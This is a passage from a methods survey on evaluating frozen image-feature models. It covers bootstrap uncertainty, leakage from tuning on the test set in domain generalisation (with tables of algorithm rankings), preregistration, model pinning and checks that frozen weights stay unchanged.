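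Sellam and colleagues' method for calculating uncertainty, the Multi-Bootstrap, also suits frozen image features. It draws backbones and test examples at random with replacement, averages over the heads on each backbone, and recalculates the difference between the two methods being compared. In a paired comparison, both methods use the same draws. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the difference varies. When Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing bias, the p-value was 0.132. Resampling only the models would have given 0.005, and resampling only the examples 0.053. The main obstacle is computing time, since each pretraining run took about 4.5 days on 16 specialised chips.

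Certified robustness, meaning proof that no sufficiently small change to an input alters the prediction, can vary even more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten training seeds and a gap of 83% between the best and worst networks.

### Cheap heads and selection on the test set

When a head trains in minutes, a team can easily fit a hundred and report the one with the best test score. It may do this without noticing, by repeatedly checking the test score and adjusting the penalty. Suppose 100 heads each have a true accuracy of 90% on waterbirds on land. With 642 test birds, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If the scores were independent, the best would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations, or three points, above the true accuracy, which is as much as the new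 loss gained in the example. Heads trained on the same features make many of the same mistakes, so the actual inflation is smaller. With a correlation of 0.75 between scores, the best would still be about 1.5 points too high on average.

Yu and colleagues measured this kind of leakage in domain generalisation. They divided the six domains in each of two datasets, DomainNet and NICO++ (photographs with different surroundings), into two groups of three, then trained networks on one group and tested them on the other. They chose the settings using either validation images from the training domains or the test accuracy itself. They could pick the best settings for each domain when testing on one at a time, but had to pick one configuration for all of them when testing on two or three together. The table shows how many points of test accuracy they gained by choosing settings on the test data.

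| Test domains | One at a time | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: doodles, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Testing on three domains reduced the leakage by 35% to 79%. It could not have made the leakage worse, because one configuration shared across the domains can never beat, on average, the best configuration for each domain. Some leakage remains, so a test set never used for tuning is still necessary. The leakage is at most 1.26 points, but that is enough to change a ranking in which many methods are close. A search over heads on cached features can cover many more settings than a search over whole networks, so it may leak more.

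Group labels create a similar problem on Waterbirds. If a method is presented as not needing group labels, Yu and colleagues consider it a form of leakage to choose its settings by worst-group accuracy.

The next table gives the full results of their rerun of ten algorithms. Each cell shows the rank, then the average accuracy over five datasets. The revised protocol uses backbones pretrained without labels and, on DomainNet and NICO++, holds out two domains at once. CORAL, MMD, SagNet and IRM, like Fishr, try to make some aspect of the network the same across domains, while Mixup makes the training data more varied.

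| Algorithm | Old protocol, ResNet-50 | Revised, ResNet-50 | Revised, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1 (72.9%) | 1 (69.0%) | 1 (73.8%) |
| CORAL | 2 (70.9%) | 3 (67.8%) | 3 (71.9%) |
| Fishr | 3 (70.2%) | 8 (65.4%) | 6 (71.8%) |
| SagNet | 4 (70.2%) | 9 (65.2%) | 9 (71.2%) |
| Mixup | 5 (69.6%) | 4 (66.3%) | 4 (71.9%) |
| Ordinary training | 6 (69.6%) | 6 (65.7%) | 5 (71.8%) |
| RSC | 7 (69.0%) | 2 (67.9%) | 2 (72.0%) |
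| Group DRO | 8 (67.6%) | 10 (64.9%) | 8 (71.3%) |
| IRM | 9 (67.5%) | 7 (65.5%) | 7 (71.6%) |
| MMD | 10 (65.8%) | 5 (65.9%) | 10 (67.0%) |

The two revised rankings have a rank correlation of 0.79 with each other. The old ranking correlates with them at 0.33 for the ResNet-50 and 0.60 for the vision transformer. Fishr and SagNet beat ordinary training under the old protocol but not in either revised ranking.

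Some changes of rank have causes other than exposure or leakage. MMD's old average was low because it scored 23.4% (± 9.5 points) on DomainNet, while it was close to ordinary training on the other four datasets. Yu and colleagues changed the range of settings they searched for MMD because its training loss had not fallen. MMD's five-place rise with the ResNet-50 therefore probably reflects the earlier training failure more than a difference in generalisation.

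As a further check, they trained the algorithms from scratch on DomainNet and NICO++, which rules out exposure through pretraining. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.26 with the old protocol's ranking and at about 0.6 with each revised protocol's. This favours the revision, but with only ten algorithms, the rough 95% intervals are −0.4 to 0.8 for the old protocol and about −0.1 to 0.9 for the revised ones. To save compute, they trained 12 models for each combination of algorithm and test instead of the 60 the usual protocol needs, but this smaller search may miss an algorithm's best settings.

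### Reporting practice in 2026

Some recent papers take steps that make it harder to adjust a result after the fact. Dolgov, for example, wrote predictions and decision rules in advance and saved them in a version-control system. Under one rule, the claim that blur and noise do harm in harsh light could stand only if removing them helped on all three seeds. It did not, so Dolgov downgraded the claim to a hypothesis. In all, five rules led Dolgov to soften or qualify earlier claims.

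Writing such rules takes little time, but they don't prevent every problem. The registration dates come from Dolgov's own repository, and no outside registry confirms them. One rule relied on a term Dolgov had not defined, and Dolgov added a late result to the conference version after learning its outcome. Registration also can't make up for too few seeds.

Pinning a model version means naming the exact release of the weights, so that a later update can't change the features unnoticed. Kargın did this for the four main backbones and used the image processor released with each. Pinning takes almost no effort, but the surrounding software can still differ. Dolgov published a digital fingerprint of every trained checkpoint but did not record the software versions on the cloud machines that ran eight of the main experiments. A pinned backbone's pretraining data may also be unknown.

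Kargın also fixed a pooling rule before seeing the results. Each of thirteen backbones used its released image embedding if it had one, and the average of its patch vectors otherwise. This prevents a researcher from trying several kinds of pooling and keeping the one that favours a preferred backbone, but the rule may suit some backbones badly. DINOv2 identified the right statue 93.1% of the time, while three backbones trained to predict hidden parts of an image did so only 46.8% to 55.6% of the time. Kargın therefore presents those scores as results under this rule, not as a limit on what the features contain. Kargın also acknowledges making some other choices while looking at the test queries.

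A programming mistake can change a backbone that is supposed to be frozen. Parreño Centeno and colleagues compared all 342 stored arrays of backbone weights before and after training the head, and required every bit to match. This check takes little computation, but identical weights can still produce different features if the preprocessing changes or the network runs in the wrong mode. Recomputing the features for a few images and comparing them with the cached ones would catch many of those errors.
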